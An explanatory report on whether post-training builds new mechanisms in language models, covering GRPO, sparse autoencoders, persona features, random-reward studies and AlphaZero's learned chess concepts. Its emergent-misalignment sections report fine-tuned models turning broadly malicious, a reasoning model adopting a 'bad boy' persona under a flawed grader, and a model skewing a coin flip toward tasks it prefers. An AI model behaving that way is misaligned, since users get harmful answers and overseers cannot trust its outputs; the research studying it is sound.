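# What evidence would show that post-training creates new mechanisms in language models

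## Pretraining, post-training and what a mechanism is

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train one in two stages. Pretraining fits the network to a very large body of text. Post-training is all later training, which turns the text predictor into a system that answers questions, follows instructions and works through problems. Much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding comes from one kind of post-training, reinforcement learning, though *Select and Improve* (2026) notes that researchers understand comparatively little about how it produces those gains. Many think reinforcement learning mostly selects and strengthens mechanisms that pretraining already built, while others think it can build new ones.

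### The training stages

In pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and outputs probabilities for the next token. Its weights are then adjusted to give the actual next token a higher probability. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and it continues text plausibly.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) contains a small example of what this objective favours. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the chat formatting that marks a user's question, and the model continued with "Pickleball". Nothing in the prompt identifies Batkin, but text like this usually goes on to name a sport. When they put the same question in chat format, the model replied that it could find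 no definitive record of him. Post-training had changed the behaviour in that setting, but the two replies alone don't show what had changed inside the model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works much like pretraining on different text. Developers collect prompts with example answers, and training raises the probability the model assigns to those answers. Researchers call it distillation when a stronger model wrote the answers.

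Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own answers rather than on example answers. The model samples several answers to a problem, an automatic checker accepts or rejects each one, and training updates the model based on the results. The name comes from *Tülu 3* (2024), an openly documented post-training recipe that combines RLVR with SFT and a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

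Developers can also apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The checker rewarded mathematics answers that matched known solutions and code that passed test cases, and a second reward went to answers in the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During this training R1-Zero learned only from its own attempts. The better-known R1 model is harder to interpret because it was trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning, so anything new in it might have come from the example answers.

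### One reinforcement learning update

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate the model's expected score on a question. GRPO replaces that estimate with the average score of several of the model's answers to the same question.

An update begins with a question, to which the current model samples a group of answers. R1-Zero's training used sixteen. The checker gives each answer a reward, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the answer stands above or below its group:

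$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose four of the sixteen answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is about +3.87 and each of the other fifteen has about −0.26. A right answer therefore has more influence on the weight update when right answers are rarer. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable.

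All the tokens in an answer share one advantage, so the update reinforces a mistake in a luckily correct answer as strongly as the steps that led to the reward. Comparing answers within the group partly corrects for this. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) shows that the update favours a pattern when it is more common among the successes than among the failures on the same question. Rejection fine-tuning, a simpler method, discards the failures and trains on the correct answers as if they were SFT examples, including any mistakes in them.

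Two further parts of the algorithm keep the model near its starting point: a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, and clipping, which limits how much a single round can change a token's probability. *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of a token with probability 0.01, which the usual setting lets rise only to 0.012 in one round. The increases compound, so twenty-five rounds at the maximum would raise the same token to about 0.95. Clipping therefore seems to favour what the base model already does less strongly than a single round suggests. Developers also loosen these restraints. *DAPO* raises the upper clipping limit and drops the drift penalty, on the grounds that training for long reasoning moves the model far from its start anyway.

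A harder restriction comes from the formula itself. If all sixteen answers fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) carries this through to the gradient, the quantity that tells the algorithm how to change the weights. With the clipping and the drift penalty left aside, it is zero too, and the model learns nothing from that problem. (A group in which every answer succeeds has the same effect, and *DAPO* filters out both kinds.)

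How often this happens depends on the model's chance of success. If each answer has probability *p* of being right, all *K* answers in a group fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that, in groups of sixteen, about 18.5% of groups carry no signal when *p* is 0.1, and 2.8% when it is 0.2. At a success rate of one in a thousand, the same formula gives about 98%. Problems this hard also occur in practice. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts on 147 of 2,000 competition problems.

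RLVR may be able to teach a model to do things it could not already do, because all problems share one set of weights. An update from an easier problem also changes the model's answers to harder ones, so a model that never solves a problem early in training may solve it later. The first success on any problem must still be sampled from the model as it is at that moment.

### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

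To describe what an update changes, we need terms for the network's internals, and a short sum can introduce them. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", and it correctly completed the line with 27. The model wrote down no intermediate step, so if it used the 9 from 4 + 5, that 9 must have been somewhere in its activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes on.

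Researchers usually can't find the 9 in a single artificial neuron. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in the activations, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons, that represents some property of the input or the computation. For example, a feature might represent "this is 4 + 5".

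The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to represent something a person can recognise. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool, the transcoder, which imitates a layer's computation instead of only reconstructing its activations. Their dictionary had 30 million features.

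In the arithmetic example, the features for "4 + 5" pushed the model towards outputting 9 by default. When other features indicated that the expression had further steps, they also fed the 9 into the computation that led to 27. Interacting features like these form a circuit, which *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) defines as a part of the network's computation that is sufficient to produce a given behaviour. A circuit's nodes are parts of the network, and its edges are the causal influences between them. In this report, "mechanism" means a set of features and components that together carry out an identifiable computation and cause the behaviour being explained. In the example, the mechanism is the set of features and components that add 4 and 5, retain the 9 and multiply it by 3.

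The causal half of that definition needs separate evidence, and tools differ in how much they provide. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to identify a property from the model's activations, such as whether the intermediate result is 9. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) trained probes on problems like "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", with a separate probe for each layer, position in the text and variable. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe recovered the value of A in only 17.9% of test cases before the model began writing its reasoning, but in over 97% during the written reasoning. So this model did its two-step sum largely while writing, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had done one in a single pass. Reinforcement learning often makes models write much more, so a new ability might consist of old internal operations in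 a longer written sequence.

A probe can also find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses a feature, researchers can steer it by adding the feature's direction to the activations and observing what the model does. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) reports that, in an arithmetic experiment, pushing the activations along a direction that a probe had associated with larger numbers made the model output a larger number in up to 73% of cases. This links the direction to the output only loosely, because any larger number counted as a success.

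In ablation, the researcher instead removes or suppresses a feature or component and checks whether the behaviour persists. In the running example, that would mean switching off the "4 + 5" features to see whether the 27 disappears. Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar test on a related feature, which they found while studying how the model adds 36 and 59. The feature represents adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It was also active in academic citations, where the model was predicting a journal's year of publication from its volume number and, implicitly, its founding date. Suppressing the feature changed the predicted year. Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 moved the prediction from 1995 to 1998, as the arithmetic requires.

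Dating a citation and adding two numbers share machinery here, though an observer who saw only the outputs could easily have taken them for separate skills. Researchers can just as easily overlook a mechanism, because these tools miss a great deal. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Failing to find a mechanism in a base model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

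### The question

Suppose a base model completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 9, and after reinforcement learning it outputs 27. The base model may already have had a mechanism for using the 9 as an input to multiplication, but the cue that activates it was too weak until training strengthened it. Or the base model may have had no mechanism for using the result of one operation as the input to another, and training created one. In either case, the model would output 9 before training and 27 after.

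When a post-trained model does something its base model did not, training may have added a computation, or it may have made an existing one run more often or at the right time. Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that this is hard to settle in ordinary language models because a behaviour that looks new may have been absent from the base model, present with a low probability, or in the pretraining data all along. In an intermediate case, training connects old parts in an arrangement the base model never used. Whether that counts as a new mechanism depends partly on how finely one divides mechanisms up, and much of the dispute is about how to do this.

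The reuse view holds that post-training only selects mechanisms the base model already has, strengthens them or changes when they operate. *Select and Improve* reaches a similar conclusion. In its experiments on mathematical reasoning, reinforcement learning largely refined patterns acquired in pretraining, and no new ones emerged.

The construction view is that post-training can build mechanisms the base model lacks. DeepSeek skipped SFT for R1-Zero hoping for this, because it hypothesized that human-written reasoning might limit what the model could discover. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, also supports this view.

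DeepSeek observed that R1-Zero checked its work and tried alternative approaches more as training went on, and that its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. But these are observations of the model's text, and they are consistent with either view. Tests that compare the two models directly are more informative. Some compare the models' outputs, using measures such as pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Others compare their internals, using tools such as the crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several models. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) applies a crosscoder to a base model and its SFT- and RL-trained descendants together.

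Whether post-training creates new mechanisms determines how far knowledge of a base model predicts the post-trained model. If the reuse view is right, a thorough study of the base model would identify the mechanisms available to the post-trained model, and post-training changes only when and how often each one is used. A dictionary of features learned on the base model should then describe the post-trained model reasonably well. If the construction view is right, a study of the base model would miss some mechanisms, most likely in the skills that reinforcement learning trained hardest, and researchers would have to examine the post-trained model to find them.

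## The case that post-training reuses what pretraining built

Predicting text well takes more than knowing which words tend to go together. To continue a worked multiplication correctly, a network needs some way of multiplying. To continue a story about two rivals for a job, it needs some representation of what each of them wants. According to the reuse view, pretraining on enough text therefore supplies nearly all the machinery a model will later use.

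Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, make this argument at length in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They write mainly about the character of AI assistants rather than about mathematical skill. In their account, a base model can simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant, which the model simulates when it answers a user.

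### Elicitation and conditioning

The persona account relies on a more general claim that post-training elicits abilities the model already has and teaches it little that is fundamentally new. Marks and colleagues describe this view as common among some AI developers and illustrate it with programming. Pretraining text contains both good and bad code, so a base model can write either, and it often writes bad code because that is often the more likely continuation. Training it to write good code then mostly changes which of the two it writes.

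They also describe a stricter version, on which fine-tuning works roughly like conditioning a probability distribution. When a base model processes a prompt *x*, it implicitly spreads its bets over hypotheses *h* about the context, such as what sort of author wrote the text. Its prediction for a continuation *y* combines what each hypothesis would predict:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, h)$$

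Training on *y* then counts as evidence about which hypothesis is right, and Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

$$P_{\text{new}}(h \mid x) \propto P(h \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, h)$$

Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to a conscientious programmer, who would leave a security hole in 1% of answers, and 10% to a malicious one, who would do so in 60%. After one training example with a security hole, exact conditioning would raise the probability of the malicious programmer to 87%. But a hypothesis that starts at zero probability stays there, however many examples follow. A model trained this way could never acquire a character or skill that pretraining hadn't given it, which makes exact conditioning the strongest form of the reuse view. The training algorithm doesn't guarantee conditioning, since an update can change any parameter in the network, so whether real training behaves this way is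 an empirical question.

Marks and colleagues expect reuse because it is the easier way to fit the post-training data. Pretraining has already produced a flexible system for modelling people with all sorts of goals. Post-training for assistants is narrow by comparison, because almost all of it consists of dialogues in which a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly have given the desired answer. Marks and colleagues compare deep learning to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones in many vertebrates rather than growing a second set from scratch. The analogy makes the expectation reasonable, but it doesn't establish how strong the bias toward reuse is. It also applies only where pretraining has left something suitable to adapt. Marks and colleagues suggest that training on exotic inputs, such as industrial sensor readings, might produce something less like a persona.

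Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the general claim has little support. They write that how far post-training is just elicitation is "very poorly understood", and the two studies they cite give conflicting evidence. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data. Donoway and colleagues found that small pretrained models, fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles, seemed to acquire the ability from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect the elicitation argument to weaken as developers scale up post-training. They say they had not noticed the persona account's predictions getting worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is an impression of how assistants behave, not a measurement of what training had built.

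### Emergent misalignment

The conditioning idea is most successful at explaining emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This makes sense if the training examples were evidence about the sort of character writing them, but is puzzling if training only taught the model to write insecure code. Conditioning also predicts that the effect will vanish if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because complying is then no sign of malice. Marks and colleagues report that it does, even though the training answers are essentially the same.

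In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on part of the model's pretraining data, then compared how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. They steered the model with each of the thousand features whose activity had risen most, and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment.

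The most powerful of the ten features responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The other nine include several features for sarcasm, one of which is most active on long passages of satirical bad advice.

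Reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment when Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model's written reasoning sometimes described it as having a "bad boy" persona. A reward is one number per answer, so it carries far less information than a written example. The researchers suggest that it could still change the model so broadly because it drew on a representation the model already had. The misalignment was also easy to undo in GPT-4o, where about 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign a model that insecure code had misaligned.

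Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open-weight models. Steering individual features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of cases. To trace the features to pretraining data, the researchers searched a million documents from an open pretraining corpus for text connected with them and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

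These studies make a good case that this change reuses old features, because they give causal evidence that steering those features can both induce and reduce it. They are less suited to finding new features. A dictionary learned from pretraining text contains features that are active on such text, so a direction created by fine-tuning would be hard to see in it. Wang and colleagues also note that their fine-tuning was brief and that longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

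### When persona features form

If post-training reuses persona features, they should exist before it starts. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. At each checkpoint, they had the model continue texts about a character called Alex, described in one version as intending harm and in the other as harmless. They used the difference between the average activations in the two cases as a direction for "evil", and found directions for sycophancy, rudeness and humour in the same way.

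Vectors that could steer the model appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and they still worked after SFT, training on preferred and rejected answers, and RLVR. But the vectors changed during pretraining. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end, where 1 would mean the same direction. In a second model, Apertus-8B, "evil" vectors taken from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the post-trained version.

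Findings on emotion detection and persona effects fit the same pattern. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), probes detected emotional content equally well in base models and their instruction-tuned versions. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much a model's answers shift when it adopts a persona. After post-training, the average shift was between 0.76 and 4.96 times the base model's, depending on the model, but the shifts generally kept their direction.

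Base models may also differ in ways that their behaviour doesn't yet show. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models that saw material about a desired persona from the first token of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, one of them scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that chance could easily explain. Most of the gap appeared only after both models had the same kind of post-training. Someone who compared only the behaviour of the base models might have concluded that post-training created the difference.

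All this evidence concerns character, which favours the reuse view because web text is full of villains, flatterers and helpful experts. RLVR rewards only correct answers, so it would be unlikely to produce a new representation of evil. In OLMo-3 it barely changed how strongly the persona vectors worked.

### The coin-flip test

Marks and colleagues also report that post-trained models mostly behave like base models outside a chat. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file. But they found exceptions, which strict conditioning would not lead us to expect.

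In one test, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user says a coin flip will decide the model's task. Heads means working out a dice probability, and tails means writing a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The text breaks off just before the user reports the result, so the next word is the user's, not the Assistant's. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variants, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The base model gave each outcome about 50%.

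A model that only predicts text should not predict that a coin will favour the Assistant. Marks and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence against the view that post-trained models still only predict text. But they offer several explanations that keep the rest of their account. For example, the Assistant's traits might affect everything the model writes, or the model might have learned to predict situations that go the way the Assistant would like. The second explanation is close to conditioning again, but with hypotheses about the whole story instead of the author. An account that can be adjusted after the fact to fit such a surprising result is hard to refute with behaviour alone.

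The test doesn't show that training built a new mechanism either. A representation of "what this character wants", learned from fiction and now also active in the user's lines, would produce the same 88%. Researchers would have to examine the model's internals to find out. Marks and colleagues note that SAEs trained on base models usually transfer well to post-trained ones, though reused features may just be the easiest to interpret. They also cite features found only in post-trained models, under 1% of the total in one study, and say they can't yet tell whether these extend the Assistant or were learned from scratch.

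### Choosing between strategies

Mathematical reasoning is a harder test because reinforcement learning rewards the skill itself. *Select and Improve* used problems for which the researchers controlled the available strategies. Each problem involves arithmetic on eleven symbols with scrambled names, so that ordinary mathematical knowledge helps less. In an evaluation problem, the model applies a series of operations to a given symbol. In an inversion problem, it gets the result and has to find the starting symbol.

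The researchers used SFT to teach three copies of a small Qwen model to solve both kinds of problem. One copy learned to work forwards from the start, one to work backwards from the end, and one saw a random mixture of the two methods. Reinforcement learning on longer problems followed. Its effect on accuracy was very different in the three cases:

| Methods taught by SFT | Before RL | After RL |
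|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The copy that had seen both methods learned to use the forward method for evaluation and the backward method for inversion, and most of this learning happened within about 40 training steps. Reinforcement learning also made the backward-only copy more reliable, raising its score on inversion problems from 38.9% to 96.0%. But neither single-method copy discovered the other method.

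The same experiments suggest how to interpret the growth of self-checking in R1-Zero. When the researchers made evaluation problems more common in training, forward reasoning became more common in the same proportion. A pattern in the model's text can therefore spread because training leads the model to use an existing method on more problems.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it first seems, though, that reinforcement learning cannot create a method. Guessing among eleven symbols gives the right answer about 9% of the time. Before reinforcement learning, the forward-only copy scored 10.7% on the long inversion problems, and the backward-only copy scored 11.9% on the long evaluation problems. Nearly all the rewards on those problems must have gone to lucky guesses, which left training with almost nothing to reinforce. So these copies failed to develop a method in runs of 500 to 1,000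 steps when they had no partial successes to build on, and they might have done better with some.

Another experiment raises the same doubt. Reinforcement learning taught a model to chain three to five small problems only if SFT had already included chains of two. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this conflicts with work by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it had learned separately. The paper also leaves open whether longer training on hard problems produces new abilities.

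### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO while assigning rewards at random. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so whatever produced the 21.4-point gain must already have been in the model.

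*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to a bias in clipping, which usually limits the rise in a token's probability to 20% in one round. This restricts rare tokens, but a token at probability 0.9 would have a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. Even when the rewards are random, this asymmetry can amplify the model's existing tendencies. Qwen already tended to reason by writing code, which was especially useful. According to a post on the newsletter Interconnects, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, code reasoning rose from about 65% of answers to over 90% under spurious rewards, and accuracy rose too.

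Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads probability across possible outputs. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the results to contamination, meaning that Qwen's training data included benchmark problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious training acts through specific layers to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. These accounts disagree about what the random rewards brought out, but they all explain the results without a new mechanism.

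The result undermines any argument that infers a new ability from a higher score alone, but we can't conclude from it that reinforcement learning never adds anything. The effect depends on the model. OLMo2-7B, for example, gained significantly only from correct rewards. Even in Qwen, correct rewards gave 7.7 points more than random ones, and we can't tell from the random-reward run where those extra points came from.

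### Comparing reinforcement learning with SFT

Most of the evidence so far compares a model with an earlier version of itself. *Scalpel vs. Hammer* (Rajani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) instead compares reinforcement learning with SFT, using the same model and the same mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning slightly improved the model's mathematics and slightly lowered its scores on tests of general knowledge. SFT produced a larger gain in mathematics and a larger loss in general knowledge.

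The researchers then looked at the weights and found that both methods changed the query and key weights most. These weights determine which earlier tokens the model draws on at each point. SFT made larger changes overall and also altered more of the middle-layer MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token position at a time. This is consistent with reinforcement learning adjusting the use of existing abilities while SFT overwrites some of them, but Rajani and colleagues call it only a "preliminary indication". They froze parts of the model during training to test whether the MLP changes explained the loss of knowledge, and the results were inconclusive. The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to its function, and a run with minor gains would be expected to leave most of the network unchanged.

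In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning only teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. If so, a base model with the right prompting from outside should perform almost as well as the trained one. They built such a hybrid for nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning alone, four with distillation, and one with SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

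To build a hybrid, they first trained a very small SAE on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. It had only 5 to 15 features, so each had to represent a broad kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They then looked for a steering vector in the base model for each kind of step. They fed the base model text written by the reasoning model, found where the two models predicted different next tokens, and adjusted the vectors to bring the base model's predictions there closer to the reasoning model's.

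When the hybrid solves a problem, the base model writes the answer while the reasoning model runs alongside it. If both predict the same next token, the base model continues. Otherwise, the SAE uses the reasoning model's activations to identify the kind of step needed next, and the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model's activations, at a strength set by a small additional network. In the pairs trained only with reinforcement learning, the hybrid added a vector on about 5% to 12% of tokens.

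For those four pairs, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the trained model, averaged over three sets of math problems. Control experiments on two of the pairs suggest that both the choice of step and the learned vectors mattered. The full procedure recovered about 77% of the gap on two of the problem sets. Choosing the kind of step at random cut this to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the learned vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model.

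For distilled models, the reported figure is only 11%. That average seems to include the model with mixed training, since the four distilled pairs alone average about 8.5%. The contrast is clearest at 32 billion parameters, where three of the reasoning models started from the same base model and reached similar accuracy. The hybrid recovered about 68% of the gap for the one trained only with reinforcement learning, and about 20% for each of the other two.

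Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones. The claim about distillation is plausible because distillation trains a model to imitate a teacher that may reason in ways the student cannot. They concede that the low figure might instead be due to their method failing to find the right vectors. If their reading is correct, the reuse view is false of post-training as a whole and can hold only for reinforcement learning. The model with mixed training also behaved like the distilled ones, so the 76% is weak evidence about the many reasoning models that receive SFT before reinforcement learning.

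### The unrecovered part of the gap

Even for reinforcement learning alone, recovering most of a gap leaves a remainder, and a new mechanism would show up there. The average of 76% hides how uneven the remainder is. On MATH-500, the results of Venhoff and colleagues for the four pairs were as follows:

| Model size | Base model | Hybrid | After RL | Gap recovered | Points left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
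| 0.5 billion | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% | 0.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% | 3.4 |
| 7 billion | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% | 11.9 |
| 32 billion | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 14.0 |

The smallest model's hybrid recovered almost all of the gain from reinforcement learning, but that gain was only nine points. The largest model gained about 35 points, and its hybrid failed to reproduce 14 of them. On a second set of competition-style problems, the two larger hybrids recovered only about 49% of the gap. They did much better on the grade-school word problems in GSM8K, where the largest recovered 94%. So the hybrids fall furthest short on harder problems and in the models that gained most from reinforcement learning. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if training had built something new.

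We would also expect this result if the hybrid were a crude copy of a model that only reuses old mechanisms. A dozen or so steering vectors can't express every distinction between one reasoning step and another, and solving difficult problems probably depends more on them. These experiments can't separate the two explanations.

Even the recovered part shows only that the base model's components, steered from outside, are enough to solve these problems. The trained model may not use those components, since two networks can reach the same answer in different ways.

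The steering also relies on the trained model throughout, using its predictions to determine when to intervene and its activations to determine which kind of step comes next. Recognising, halfway through a solution, that the last line needs checking may be a substantial computation. Venhoff and colleagues count this as timing and reserve "mechanism" for the operations being timed, such as the checking itself. But the behaviour also depends on the computation that does the timing, so that computation is a mechanism in the broader sense. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened a signal the base model already had, or it may have built a new one. The hybrid cannot distinguish these possibilities because it takes the signal from the trained model.

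## The case from AlphaZero that reinforcement learning can build new concepts

DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi at a superhuman level, and it learned all three without seeing a human game. Its neural network started with random weights, so it had no representation of a trapped queen or an exposed king for training to select or strengthen. Any such representation in the trained network must have come from reinforcement learning. This is the best-known argument for the construction view, and even Marks and colleagues, who mostly expect reuse, cite AlphaZero.

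### Learning from self-play and search

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) describes how training improves both outputs. The system plays against itself, and before each move it explores possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search. The search uses the network to suggest moves and evaluate the resulting positions, then produces revised move probabilities. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the revised ones and its estimate comes closer to the actual result. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better targets.

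The search can improve on the network's guesses because it doesn't always follow the likeliest move. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program for Go, used a similar search, which Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) set out in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. At each step, it explores the move *a* in position *s* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

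Here *Q* is the average value of the continuations explored so far, *P* is the probability the network gave the move, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose two moves look equally good, but the network gives one 70% and the other 5%. The search begins with the first, whose bonus *u* shrinks with each visit. After 13 visits the two bonuses are equal, since 0.70/14 is 0.05, and the search starts trying the second move too. If the second move is better, its *Q* rises and it receives most of the remaining visits. Training would then push the network towards a move it had rated at 5%.

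### Human concepts without human games

McGrath and colleagues studied what the network learned from this process. They used 116 chess concepts of their own and others from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers wrote formulas for concepts like king safety. For each concept, they trained linear probes on the network's activations at every layer and at many points in training. The positions for the probes came from human games, which AlphaZero never trained on.

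At the start of training, with random weights, the probes generally performed poorly. Many concepts remained hard to detect until about 32,000 training steps. After that, probe accuracy rose rapidly across the first half of the network's layers and levelled off in the later ones. Because the probes used the same positions throughout, the improvement must have come from changes in the network. The longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports that a second training run developed in a very similar way, and that AlphaZero's evaluations depended mainly on material (which pieces each side has) early in training, while king safety and mobility became important only later.

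McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that probes show only correlation. This limitation matters less for AlphaZero than it would for a language model, because AlphaZero started with random weights, and a network with random weights can't play strong chess. Training must therefore have built the mechanisms that produce its strong moves, whether or not the probes have found them. Surprisingly, the probes also show that many of the network's representations correspond to concepts people already had.

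The correspondence is incomplete, and in places it weakens as AlphaZero improves. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score became harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a related drop across the layers of a different chess network, where probes detected human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. Such a drop might mean that the network computes something new, or that it stores the old concept in a form a linear probe can't detect.

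### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked directly for concepts that AlphaZero had and human players lacked. They published a revised version in PNAS in 2025, titled *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it, like a feature, as a direction in the network's activations.

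To find a direction without knowing in advance what it means, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with an inferior line from the same search. If a plan works by increasing something, such as the activity of the pieces, a direction representing it should be more active along the preferred line. The researchers therefore looked for a vector *v* that solves

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\top} z_t^{+} \ge v^{\top} z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

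where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after *t* moves of the preferred and inferior lines. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so in practice the first score has to exceed the second by some margin.) Minimising the sum of the absolute values keeps most entries of *v* at zero, which makes the concept simpler. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed. This is a convex optimisation problem, a kind that computers can solve reliably.

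Many vectors can satisfy a few inequalities, and most of them probably mean nothing. To narrow the choice, the researchers added additional inferior lines that branched off at later moves. They then kept only the vectors that passed two more tests.

One test of a concept was whether another network could learn it from examples. The researchers collected positions in which the best line of play satisfied the same inequalities, and trained a student network on them. They kept a concept if it helped the student improve on similar positions, using random positions as a control.

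The researchers also tested for novelty. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. In two late layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned more independent directions than those from the grandmasters' games. AlphaZero's positions themselves varied less by the same measure, so more varied positions can't explain the difference. The researchers then selected concepts that contained information found in the activations from AlphaZero's games but missing from those for the human games.

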